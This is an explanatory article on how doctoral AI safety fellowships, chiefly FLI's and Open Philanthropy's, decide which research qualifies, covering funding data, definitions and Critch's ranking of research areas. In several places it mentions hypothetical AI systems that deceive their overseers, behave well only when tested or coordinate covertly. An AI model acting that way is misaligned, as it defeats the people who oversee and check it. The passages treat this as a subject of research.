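# Strict and broad definitions of safety research in selecting doctoral fellows

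## What doctoral safety fellowships are and what is disputed

A doctoral safety fellowship pays for a student's PhD in the expectation that the research will help make artificial intelligence safer. The larger awards cover university fees and a living stipend for about five years. Some of the funders are philanthropies worried that a future AI system, far more capable than its designers, could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. They want more researchers to work on preventing that, and they have to decide which research and which students qualify.

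A programme's *scope rule* is the text and practice by which it decides which research qualifies. A *strict* rule limits funding to work explicitly aimed at reducing catastrophic or existential risk from AI. A *broad* rule also admits related or mainstream research in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data), either because the student is strong or because the results may help reduce those risks. Two funders with the same goal can choose opposite rules, so the dispute is more about which rule works than about values.

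### How students pay for a doctorate

Few American doctoral students in computing live mainly off their own money. Most have a research assistantship, in which a professor pays the student from a grant and trains them on the grant's project. Others have a teaching assistantship, in which the university pays them to teach. A fellowship goes directly to the student, who can use it at any school, as the Association of American Universities (AAU) explains.

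The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, surveys new doctorate recipients about how they mainly funded their studies. In NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support*, which covers 2024, 57.7% of the 2,217 respondents in computer and information sciences named a research assistantship or traineeship (a place on a department's training grant). Another 15.9% named teaching, 14.9% a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant, and 7.5% their own resources. Computer and information sciences is a wider category than machine learning, so these figures are only a guide. Students on temporary visas, who made up more than half of the respondents, relied on research assistantships more often than citizens and permanent residents did (63.8% against 48.8%) and on fellowships less often (11.4% against 20.0%).

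A fellowship from an outside philanthropy is probably a good deal rarer than the 14.9% suggests. Universities themselves fund most fellowships and teaching posts, according to NCSES's *Education, Training, and Academic R&D*, while federal research grants pay for nearly half of research assistantships. (Those figures describe science and engineering as a whole in 2019, and most students combined several sources.)

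A doctoral student on a research assistantship works mostly on whatever the professor's grant is for. If nobody in the department has a grant to study catastrophic risk from AI, a student who wants to study it has to persuade a professor or find other money. An outside fellowship removes the financial part of that problem. In *Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students*, an interview study of 23 US students, participants described more freedom over their projects and their choice of advisor (the professor who supervises the thesis), along with a sense of recognition. How much freedom they had also depended on the advising, when the fellowship came and who gave it. All 23 had held a fellowship, so the study can't measure how much less freedom similar students had without one.

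The anthropologist John Hawks pays more attention to timing in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant*, an opinion piece about a large federal award. A student who wins the award before choosing a graduate programme can look for the best mentor in the country without worrying much about what each university can pay. A student who wins it a year or two later has usually picked an advisor already, and some departments use the university money it frees to admit more students. Hawks offers this as an observation, without measurements. If he is right, a late award partly funds an extra student elsewhere in the department, working on a subject the fellowship's funder never considered.

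### The two main programmes

The Open Phil AI Fellowship, funded by the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, selected classes of doctoral students in AI and machine learning from 2018 to 2022. It is an example of the broad approach. The funder wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, but it chose promising researchers and let them work out for themselves which research would help.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, started the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety in 2021. The fellowship is an example of the strict approach because FLI supports students only for work that meets its published definition of AI existential safety research.

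The two fellowships offer nearly the same funding. Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* lists tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend and another $10,000 a year for research expenses, through the fifth year of the PhD. Fellows could take the money to another research group or university. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* offers five years of tuition and fees, the same $40,000 stipend at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. FLI also refunds short-listed applicants' fees for applying to up to five doctoral programmes, which helps people at the early stage, when Hawks says an award changes most. Five years is slightly less than the median time for an American doctorate in this field, which is 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*.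 Both funders allowed for extensions.

These are small programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) records about $2,325,000 over five years for a class of eight, or roughly $290,000 a student. The amounts in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* for the four classes from 2019 to 2022 total about $7.5 million. FLI names 15 doctoral fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2025. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024 alone, so neither funder supported enough students to shift the field by numbers alone. If the fellowships matter, it is because they led particular people to do something they would not otherwise have done, or because others noticed what the awards rewarded.

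Neither programme is taking applications. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its fellowship is "on pause until further notice". FLI closed its last doctoral round on November 21, 2025 and says it will accept no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme's direction. According to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and its doctoral awards in US-China AI governance. The page gives no date for a return. Neither organisation appears to have announced anything newer by early October 2026.

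Both still work on AI risk. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for AI safety initiatives that was live in September 2026, is for founders of new projects rather than doctoral students. A student who wants support this autumn can apply to a much smaller related scheme, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which is for research on how AI systems cooperate and conflict with one another and with people. The deadline is December 20, 2026. The fellowship provides $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but this year it does not cover tuition or living costs. A student still needs an assistantship to live on and has to accept the constraints that come with it.

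### What the words mean

Much of the argument depends on terms that people use loosely. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, tried to distinguish them in a 2020 essay for students and researchers choosing a field with existential risk in mind.

*AI safety*, in Critch's usage, means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, so it includes a thesis on keeping self-driving cars from colliding. *AI existential safety* is the special case of preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction, or worse. A thesis in this area might develop a test for whether a system has acquired an objective that rewards it for deceiving its overseers. Critch grants that uniting people under the phrase "AI safety" may help build a coalition, but he objects to treating the phrase as if it always meant existential safety. By his definitions, a fellowship advertised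 for "AI safety" is also open to researchers working on car collisions.

*Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. Critch distinguishes intent alignment, where the system only has to try, from impact alignment, where it also has to succeed. A typical thesis would be on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their actions and then helps to achieve it. The method relies on a model of how people's actions relate to what they value, and if that model is wrong, the program can behave arbitrarily badly.

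People often treat alignment and existential safety as the same thing, and Critch said that his worry about this was about half of his motivation for the essay. Alignment research mostly considers one person and one system, but a catastrophe might come from many systems that belong to many institutions. For example, two rival companies could each have software that does exactly what its owner wants, and the competition between them could still end badly for everyone else. A thesis can therefore succeed completely as alignment research and leave much of the existential problem unsolved.

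Open Philanthropy's definition was narrower than Critch's in one respect. It required that systems robustly try to do what their designers intended even when the systems become much more capable than the designers. Making a customer-service chatbot follow instructions is alignment work under Critch's definition, but under Open Philanthropy's it counts only if the method has some chance of working on far more powerful systems.

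Many computer scientists do three other kinds of research without any thought of extinction. *Robustness* is a model's ability to keep working on unfamiliar or deliberately hostile inputs; a student might train an image classifier to withstand kinds of attack that were not used in training. *Fairness* research is work to prevent unjustified differences in how systems treat groups or individuals, for instance by checking that software that predicts reoffending does not discriminate by race. *Capabilities research* is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more competent in general, such as a thesis on better generative models, which produce text or images.

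Students' research doesn't always fit neatly into these categories. Open Philanthropy described Cassidy Laidlaw, a fellow in the 2022 class, as working on both uncertainty in reward learning and robustness to unforeseen attacks. Reward learning is a way of teaching a system its goals, so it belongs to alignment. Alex Tamkin, in the 2020 class, worked on unsupervised learning, according to Open Philanthropy. This means learning from unlabelled data, and its results could serve almost any purpose. Robustness and fairness are the *borderline fields*, which a broad rule admits but a strict rule admits only if the student gives a further argument connecting the work to catastrophe.

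### What is in dispute

**Which work reduces the risk?** A strict rule makes most sense if research helps prevent catastrophe mainly when it is aimed at doing so. A broad rule makes more sense if useful methods come from all over machine learning and nobody can predict where. People who worry about extinction disagree even about how much a single field helps. Open Philanthropy listed reliability, its heading for robustness and related problems, among its promising topics, partly because an unreliable system might learn the wrong objective. Critch thought contributions to one large part of robustness research were not particularly helpful, and rated fairness well above it. A funder who followed Critch would therefore not draw the line between "technical safety" and "ethics", where many people would expect it.

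**Which students would otherwise do something else?** A funder's money buys the award's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what the student does with the award and what the student would have done without it. A student who was already going to write a thesis on detecting deceptive AI systems, funded by a professor's grant, easily passes any strict rule, but the award may change only who pays for the thesis. Under a broad rule, a gifted robustness student who has never thought about catastrophic risk may take the money and carry on as before, or he may meet the other fellows and change direction, in which case the award has had a large effect. Neither rule guarantees an effect, and a list of winners can't show whether there was one because it doesn't include what they would have done without the award.

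FLI limits awards for students already in a PhD to those who would otherwise lack funding for existential safety research, whereas Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who had other funding but liked the fellowship's mission and community. What students would do without an award also depends on what other funding is available. Harvard Gazette's *Alumni rally to support next generation of researchers* (2026) describes a fall in the number of federally funded fellowships. If that continues, more students will depend on a professor's grant, and a given safety fellowship may change more theses than it did in 2018.

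Current programmes already define "safety" broadly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and requires no particular degree, includes ethics, robustness and privacy-preserving methods among its priority areas, as well as the oversight of AI agents. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* reports that the company Mace AI is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia under the headings of interpretability, explainability, safety and trustworthiness.

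Defenders of a broad definition can argue that it attracts talented people and makes the subject respectable in ordinary departments. Critics fear *safety-washing*, in which people present work as safety progress although it does not disproportionately improve safety. Funding encourages this because students and professors can qualify for it by *relabelling*, or describing unchanged research in the funder's vocabulary. Critics also fear *dilution*, a fall in the share of work labelled safety research that is aimed at catastrophic risk.

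Dilution of research on catastrophic risk can easily be mistaken for a decline in it. If 20 of 40 safety theses concern catastrophic risk in one year and 30 of 100 do a few years later, the share has fallen from 50% to 30%, but the number has grown by half. Whether the field is worse off depends on whether students, employers and later funders can still find those 30 theses, and on whether the other 70 used money or supervisors that the 30 needed.

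## How strict and broad eligibility rules are worded

The published rules of the two main fellowships are a few paragraphs each, and much of the difference between them is in small phrases such as "to the extent that" and "a compelling case". The rules are closer than the labels strict and broad suggest. Neither funder banned a topic outright, and Open Philanthropy asked more about a student's motives than FLI does.

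### The Future of Life Institute's definition

The Future of Life Institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Research qualifies if it either analyzes the danger of such a catastrophe or is technical work against it.

The analysis branch covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which kinds of research would reduce the risk. A student might set out a group of technical problems and argue that solving them would make AI less dangerous, or argue that someone else's list of problems is misguided. In FLI's other example, a student specifies a property that makes a system much more or less likely to cause a catastrophe and provides a way to measure it.

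The technical branch covers work that "could, if successful," help humanity reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". Under this wording, a student doesn't have to show that the project will probably work. But "extremely low levels" is a demanding target, since plenty of useful research would only make a disaster somewhat less likely. FLI requires only that the research help reach that target, so partial contributions probably qualify, though reasonable selectors could disagree about how large a contribution must be.

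FLI attaches a condition to some of its examples of technical research. Interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and verification (proving that a system meets a formal specification) count "to the extent that" they help someone analyse whether the system's future behaviour could cause an existential catastrophe, possibly in situations unlike those it has already been in. A student who builds a tool to show which part of a scan led an image classifier to diagnose a tumour is doing interpretability research, but the tool reveals little about what a powerful system would do in a new situation. A tool for detecting whether a language model behaves well only during tests would meet the condition much more easily. Analysis of formalisms, the mathematical frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI, likewise counts to the extent that it helps to predict and mitigate existential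 catastrophes.

FLI sets no such condition for research on a system's objectives. It describes this research as ensuring that the objectives don't reward the system for deceiving its overseers or amassing resources, so the description already includes the danger. The list also includes, without a condition, work on cybersecurity threats to the integrity of advanced AI, such as an outsider tampering with a model.

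The phrase "to the extent that" in FLI's definition allows for partial relevance, which makes the definition hard to apply when an award must be either granted or refused. A thesis might have one chapter on dangerous behaviour in new situations and three on making explanations faster to compute. The definition gives no threshold for how much of the thesis must be relevant.

Under another of FLI's examples, the research that qualifies can change over time. A student can qualify by solving problems that research in the analysis branch has identified as important, or by building benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) that help others work on them. If someone writes a convincing paper on why a neglected part of robustness matters for extinction risk, a thesis on that subject can qualify without any change to FLI's text. The definition leaves open who has to find the paper convincing,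 and an ambitious applicant could probably find a published argument for the importance of many subjects.

### What does "not automatically count"

FLI also names two kinds of research that do "not automatically count". The first is work to prevent catastrophes that fall short of existential ones, such as keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding or making sure that recidivism prediction, which forecasts who will reoffend, doesn't discriminate by race. FLI considers this work valuable but outside the scope of the fellowship. The second is making AI systems more competent in general, through better generative modelling or through agents that can pursue objectives in partially observable environments, where they can't see everything that matters.

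The rules do not name robustness as either a qualifying example or an exclusion, so a student who trains image classifiers to withstand hostile inputs has to work out how her research fits them. She might present it as a way to defend advanced systems against attackers or to predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, but either description needs some argument.

Research of either excluded kind can still qualify if it belongs to a "coherent plan for generalizing and applying" it to minimise existential risk, so eligibility depends on the purpose of the research. Suppose two students run the same experiments on the same self-driving car. Anna wants to reduce road accidents, while Ben treats the car as a small-scale example of a machine that has to detect situations it can't interpret, and he intends to try the same method on far more powerful AI agents. Only Ben's thesis can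 qualify under FLI's wording.

Ben's plan must cover both "generalizing", which means that the method carries over from cars to systems that could cause an existential catastrophe, and "applying", which means that somebody then uses it on those systems. It is unclear whether Ben must do all of this during his doctorate or can contribute one piece to a laboratory's longer programme. Taken literally, "coherent" is also a fairly low standard, since a plan can be consistent and still rest on a false assumption about how future systems will work.

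A test of purpose is harder to apply than a list of banned subjects. Selectors can usually tell from a title whether a thesis is about car collisions, but they mostly have to learn its purpose from what the applicant writes. Anna could write a paragraph like Ben's and then do the research she had always intended. A plain ban on collision avoidance would prevent this relabelling, but it would also exclude Ben.

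FLI seems to have been content with the main part of its definition. When Chen and Jin, two 2022 fellows, advertised the 2023 awards, they described the two branches in the same terms FLI used for its most recent round.

### Open Philanthropy's mandate and topic list

Open Philanthropy relied less on a definition of safety research and more on the researcher's judgment. Its fellows had "a broad mandate" to think through which kinds of AI research were likely to be most valuable, discuss their ideas with other students and professors, and act on their own conclusions. However, the last version of its application page gave a good deal of guidance about the conclusions the funder hoped they would reach.

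The funder chose its suggested topics by imagining that developers would build very powerful AI with the methods most common at the time. It then asked how those methods might fail to produce aligned systems, and what research would make failure less likely. Its technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and other researchers interested in alignment, supplied many of the examples. Most of the examples fell under three headings.

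*Reward learning* research looks for ways to teach a system what people want, which is hard to write down in full. A system given an oversimplified goal, such as maximising the money in a bank account, might commit crimes to achieve it. *Reliability* includes robustness, but a thesis in this area might also deal with corrupted training data or with calibration, a system's ability to judge how uncertain it should be. *Interpretability* covers methods for inspecting a model's workings and understanding its decisions. If people can identify the goal a system has learned, they may be able to tell whether that goal will lead to the behaviour they want.

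Within these topics, Open Philanthropy wanted reward-learning methods that would keep working as systems got better at finding loopholes, and that would let a system far exceed its operators' abilities while still doing what they wanted. In imitation learning, for example, where a system learns by copying human actions, the funder named surpassing the human demonstrator as one of the problems that bear on alignment, so a thesis on copying the demonstrator slightly more accurately would be a weaker fit. It warned that some work on the listed topics would have nothing to do with alignment. FLI makes much the same point with the phrase "to the extent that", but makes it a condition of funding.

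Open Philanthropy also expected applications on subjects outside its three headings, and would support a student if there was "a compelling case" that the student's future research would reduce global catastrophic risk. Fairness isn't one of the headings, so a fairness student would have needed to make that case, much as she would need a coherent plan for FLI. The two funders also had similar disasters in mind. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risks" to mean scenarios destabilising enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or cause extinction. Its "worsen" is perhaps a little wider than FLI's "drastically curtails".

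The larger difference is in how an applicant could qualify. Open Philanthropy accepted research plans on topics it considered directly valuable, but also accepted evidence that the student was "reasoning carefully" about how the research related to the risks. It explained that it could learn more from a student's motivations and reasoning than from their immediate plans.

This second route makes the rule broad. Under FLI's definition, an applicant's reasoning helps show that the research is relevant, whereas Open Philanthropy could count the reasoning itself as the qualification. Suppose a first-year student explains why hostile inputs might matter for very capable systems, admits that her present work on image classifiers probably won't help much, and describes what she would need to learn before choosing a better project. FLI would have difficulty funding her present work under its definition,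 but Open Philanthropy might have seen her statement as a good sign, especially since its fellows could change topics later.

### Whether Open Philanthropy's rule tightened

The early wording put much less emphasis on catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* gives four reasons for choosing the first fellows: they were academically strong, knew the technical material, reasoned carefully, and wanted to put the "long-term, large-scale impacts of AI" at the centre of their research. Those impacts could be good or bad, so a student who wanted to spend a career on AI's contribution to medicine would seem to fit. The first class also included Noam Brown, who built a poker program that beat top human players, although his work on games with hidden cards is close to one of FLI's examples of research that doesn't automatically count.

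Open Philanthropy gave the same four reasons for the class of 2019 and every later class. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* still includes the phrase about long-term, large-scale impacts. Anyone who read only the announcements would conclude that the rule never changed.

The wording for applicants changed within a year. In October 2020, UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) told graduate students that Open Philanthropy wanted people interested in "increasing the probability of positive outcomes from transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on civilisation as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The fellowship was open to students interested in "any research topic within AI". A year later, Open Philanthropy advertised the next round on a mailing list for women in machine learning and asked for students who wanted to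 make AI's long-term, large-scale impacts a focus of their work.

In the last version of the application page, by contrast, Open Philanthropy asked for students interested in research directions that reduce the probability of a global catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The student interested in medicine fits the 2020 notice but has no obvious place here. The rule therefore became stricter about the kind of benefit a student had to aim for and the argument they had to make. The range of topics hardly narrowed, since the fellowship was open to any AI topic in 2020 and students could still choose any AI topic later if they had a good enough case for it.

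The change was probably smaller in practice than the wording suggests. The funder classified the fellowship under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" from the first class onwards, so an attentive applicant in 2018 could already have guessed what the money was for. The last version of the page still describes positive outcomes from transformative AI as a major priority. The Santa Barbara notice is a short repost by a university and may have left out guidance from the funder's own site.

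Judging the rule by its results requires knowing when it took effect. The last version names Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, among the groups working on alignment, so that version dates from 2021 or later. By then the funder had already received applications for its 2021 class, and it chose only one more class after that. If the catastrophic-risk criterion was added in that revision, it applied to at most one of the five classes, and the others are evidence about the looser wording.

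### Topic, argument and motive

The terms "strict" and "broad" do not distinguish between three things that a funder can restrict separately: the topic of the research, the argument connecting the topic to catastrophic risk, and the student's motives for doing the research.

| Rule | Topic | Argument linking it to risk | Student's motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No outright ban, but collision avoidance, recidivism prediction and general competence are out by default | Necessary, and a coherent plan is necessary for the topics out by default | No test of belief or concern in the definition, only a plan to do the research |
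| UCSB GradPost notice of Open Philanthropy's 2020 round | Any topic within AI | None in the notice | Interest in good outcomes from transformative AI |
| Open Philanthropy, last version | Any topic in AI or machine learning, with three suggested headings | A compelling case, which careful reasoning about relevance could support | Interest in research that reduces catastrophic risk |

The two funders' rules are most alike in how they treat research topics. FLI uses the topic mainly to decide how much applicants must justify their work, with a presumption in favour of students working on deception and against those working on generative models. Open Philanthropy had no list of excluded topics, but students whose work fell under one of its suggested headings also had less to justify.

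They differ more on whether an applicant must already be able to connect the research to existential catastrophe. FLI requires that connection, whereas Open Philanthropy was willing to fund someone who was thinking well about it but hadn't yet found it. Open Philanthropy's approach will appeal to anyone who believes that good researchers find important problems if they have time and the right people around them, but it will look riskier to anyone who thinks that most students continue with whatever they started.

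Open Philanthropy's criteria were stricter about motives than FLI's, although FLI's definition is usually called the strict one. A student might privately consider the risk of extinction tiny but find deception in language models a fascinating technical problem. Her thesis could satisfy every clause of FLI's definition. Open Philanthropy would have had more reason to hesitate, because it made interest in reducing the risk a criterion and considered motivation a guide to future work.

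Each funder's choice makes some sense given its goal. A student can change projects during a doctorate, and an argument about the first project may not apply to the second. The student's motives are more likely to last, so a funder who hopes to influence a whole career has a reason to select on them. A funder who wants particular problems solved has more reason to select on the argument. But motives are the hardest of the three to verify, and an applicant who knows what the funder hopes to hear can say it.

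Many applicants would satisfy both rules. Five of the 11 fellows in Open Philanthropy's 2022 class also held FLI awards, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally.

### Other calls from 2025 and 2026

Other funders have combined the three restrictions differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation is fairly strict about topic but lenient about whether the research addresses catastrophe. Its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is for current and prospective doctoral students working in cooperative AI. For the 2026 awards, the foundation wanted applicants to have a specific interest in "multi-agent/cooperation problems involving AI systems" and to propose work that aimed to contribute to "societally beneficial AI development". Preventing a catastrophe is one social benefit among many, so a student could meet the second condition without mentioning extinction.

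Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists three selection criteria: the potential impact of the research, academic excellence, and a clear commitment to multi-agent and cooperation problems. This commitment is to a set of problems, so it differs from the interest in reducing catastrophic risk that Open Philanthropy looks for. The class of 14 includes both a project on how AI agents might coordinate covertly and a student who designs AI tools to help groups of people deliberate. A thesis on how one model deceives its only user would suit FLI well but would fit poorly here. However, the foundation's topic is close to the one that Critch thought alignment research neglected, the danger from many systems acting for many institutions.

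OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is a non-doctoral programme lasting just under five months, and OpenAI (2026) invited engineers and practitioners as well as researchers. It sought work on safety questions that matter for "existing and future systems", so projects on the failings of today's chatbots and on the oversight of much more capable agents are both eligible. Its broad list of priority areas includes high-severity misuse, which is close to what the catastrophic-risk funders worry about, and ends with "among others". In the announcement, OpenAI does not ask applicants for an argument about catastrophe or set a criterion about motives. It gives priority to research ability, technical judgment and execution, and expects a substantial output by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. Because the programme is short and has a definite product, OpenAI has less reason than a doctoral funder to care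 what a fellow will want to study in four years.

A fellowship can also set requirements for an applicant's training. The Computing Research Association (CRA) plans to open applications for its next Trustworthy AI Research Fellowship in early 2027. Applicants must have finished a PhD in a computing-related field one to three years before applying, so this is not a doctoral award either. They also need interdisciplinary experience in the social sciences. Many students of alignment or robustness would not meet that requirement, however relevant their research was.

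The Future of Life Institute created a separate doctoral award, the *US China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, for a subject outside its technical definition of safety research. The fellowship has its own research priorities. A funder that can create a separate award doesn't have to broaden a technical rule to admit a student of international politics, or turn that student away.

Company doctoral fellowships give an idea of how eligibility rules are worded when the funding isn't meant for safety. Preotiuc (2025), in *Applications Open*, invited applications for Bloomberg's 2026–2027 Data Science Ph.D. Fellowship from outstanding students "advancing the frontiers of data science, AI and their applications". A strong student working on robustness could presumably apply on the quality of her research alone. To get her thesis funded by FLI as existential safety research, she would have to explain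 convincingly how better robustness lowers the chance of catastrophe.

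## How far robustness, fairness and general machine learning reduce catastrophic risk

FLI asks a student in a borderline field to connect her work to existential catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy asked for a compelling case. She might argue that her method will also work on much stronger systems, that her results will help governments regulate AI, or that she is learning something she can later apply to a more dangerous problem. Researchers who take the risk of extinction seriously disagree about how good these arguments are, and their disagreements do not follow the familiar division that treats robustness as safety and fairness as ethics.

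### How a borderline field could help

In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Stephen Casper gives examples of methods that could carry over to stronger systems. Making self-driving cars work well would require better ways to keep a system reliable and to detect situations it can't handle. Improving recommender systems, which choose what people see online, would require distinguishing what people want from what they only seem to want. Casper doubts that anyone could solve such problems without producing tools that others could adapt when the stakes are higher.

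Some failures of powerful systems may have no equivalent in a car, though. A car that misjudges a wet road is driving as well as it can, and engineers can find out afterwards what the road was like. A more capable system might behave well only when it detects a test, and it might mislead the people checking it. A method that helps a car cope with rain wouldn't necessarily reveal that deception. Carmakers also have good commercial reasons to pay for research on driving in rain themselves. If that research succeeds, companies can deploy autonomous systems sooner, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

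Research can also help by showing that a regulation is feasible. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, uses the term *governance demand* for social and political pressure on AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. People might demand, for example, that AI be fair or that it not cause human extinction. Legislators usually need some sign that a requirement is technically achievable before imposing it. If the necessary method is ten years of research away, a company can easily call the demand unreasonable, but this is harder once computer scientists have published the method. Critch wants researchers to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on them early, without exaggerating how complete their solutions are. He considers this the most important work a computer scientist can do for existential safety.

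A company has little reason to pay for proof that an expensive rule is feasible, so outside funding could make more difference here than in making cars reliable. But the rule has to be a good one. Daniel Filan, replying to Critch, pointed out that many demands for regulation are unjust or do little for existential safety. For instance, established companies sometimes capture a regulator and end up with lenient rules for themselves and strict ones for new competitors. Critch answered that fairness was a useful demand because people fight less when things are fairer, and that he cared more that researchers had started thinking about it than whether they had found the best definition. Filan accepted that giving many more people a say over AI companies would probably help, since nearly everyone wants humanity to survive.

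A student may also learn things in a borderline field that she can use elsewhere. Critch scores this educational value separately from the helpfulness of the research. He gives multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error while interacting with one another, 2/10 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use the results mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He gives it 6/10 for educational value because researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make such groups behave well. However, his educational scores are for researchers who already care about existential safety. A student who doesn't may learn just as much and never apply it to that problem. Even a motivated student might have learned more by working on existential safety from the start.

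### Critch's ranking

Critch scored ten research areas. The *helpfulness* scores estimate the effect of contributing to an area when anyone can use the results, including for harm. The *neglect* scores estimate how far technical progress lags behind what he thinks is necessary. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and deferred to essentially nobody else when choosing them, so their value is mainly in the reasoning behind them.

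| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form that can guide a system | 1/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Systems that learn while interacting with one another | 2/10 | 6/10 | 4/10 |
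| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended effects while doing a task | 4/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines deal with one another | 6/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| Fairness | Preventing unjustified differences in treatment | 6/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
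| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what systems do | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness deals with unfamiliar conditions rather than hostile inputs. Critch thinks companies will mostly use progress in it to deploy more AI more quickly. They need reliable products, so they have plenty of reason to fund the research themselves. He also thinks researchers in this field seldom reflect on society or human values, and so fail to see the consequences of the technology they are helping to build.

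Critch makes a similar argument about preference learning, which includes the reward-learning research that Open Philanthropy suggested to applicants. He thinks companies will probably use it to model customers just well enough to sell them products or get them to click on advertisements. He extends the argument to alignment research in general, saying that progress brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves countries less time to negotiate treaties about them. A funder who agreed with him would doubt the value of much of the research that both fellowships existed to support.

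Critch gives fairness 6/10 for four reasons. Fairness researchers have to think about how to express a value that serves a whole society. They become more aware of the people their inventions affect. Concern about fairness may also discourage a small group from deploying a powerful system too early, since it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. And the research meets an existing public demand, which helps establish that governments can regulate AI. None of these benefits requires the student to have thought about extinction. Critch admits that most fairness research had other aims, and hopes more people who care about existential safety will take it up.

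Critch gives interpretability 8/10, partly because developers who understand their systems are less likely to misjudge them. He thinks the most important benefit may be diplomatic, since institutions and countries that can see how one another's AI systems work may find it easier to cooperate and agree on treaties.

Critch rates fairness as more helpful than robustness, though robustness is usually considered closer to AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical side of AI safety to an agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Robustness to changed conditions is one of its five problems, whereas fairness is central to the separate tradition of AI ethics. FLI likewise excludes some fairness work but not robustness. If Critch is right, a funder who admits borderline fields based on their resemblance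 to alignment will tend to admit the less helpful ones.

A funder needs to consider how neglected a field is as well as its helpfulness score, since a useful field may already have enough people. Critch thought the neglect of fairness had fallen from 7/10 to 3/10 between 2015 and 2020. He expected the neglect of interpretability to fall from 6/10 to 2/10 by 2030, as companies found it useful for developing products. The objection that others would do the work anyway therefore applies to some of his favoured fields as well as to robustness. It applies least to accountability, which he rated both helpful and badly neglected.

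### Replies from Christiano and Shah

Critch's case against robustness depends on how companies decide when to release a system. In the comments on Critch's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that Critch seemed to assume companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Better research would then lead companies to release systems earlier, but the released systems would be no more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that companies consider several qualities together, such as reliability and speed.

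To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a system starts with 3 points for reliability and 3 for speed, and gains one point of each every year. On Critch's assumption, the company releases it when reliability reaches 5; on Christiano's, when the two scores add up to 10. Either way, the company releases it in year 2, with 5 points for each. Now suppose robustness research adds 2 points to reliability at the start.

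| | Release | Reliability at release | Speed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra research, either assumption | Year 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra research, Critch's assumption | Immediately | 5 | 3 |
| Extra research, Christiano's assumption | Year 1 | 6 | 4 |

Robustness research brings the release forward under both assumptions, but it produces a more reliable system only under Christiano's. Critch confirmed that Christiano had understood him. He thinks reliability dominates release decisions so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. He added that he wasn't telling people to fear robustness research and still thought it worth learning about.

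Chatbots seem to fit Christiano's assumption better. *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (Christiano, 2022) noted that the recently released ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when users objected. OpenAI evidently valued the chatbot's other qualities enough to accept these errors. Companies may demand more reliability from systems that control machinery or money, so Critch's assumption could be closer to the truth for those systems.

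Christiano also thought that Critch had undersold the problem that robustness researchers are trying to solve. Critch imagines people delegating a million tasks to AI systems, any one of which could lead to disaster. To be even 55% sure that all of them are safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each (0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55). A thousand successful trials in a controlled setting can't provide that assurance, especially if conditions change. Critch gives this as the main reason robustness is educational. Christiano replied that working out whether a system will keep a property it had in training is basically the goal of the field. He said many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training.

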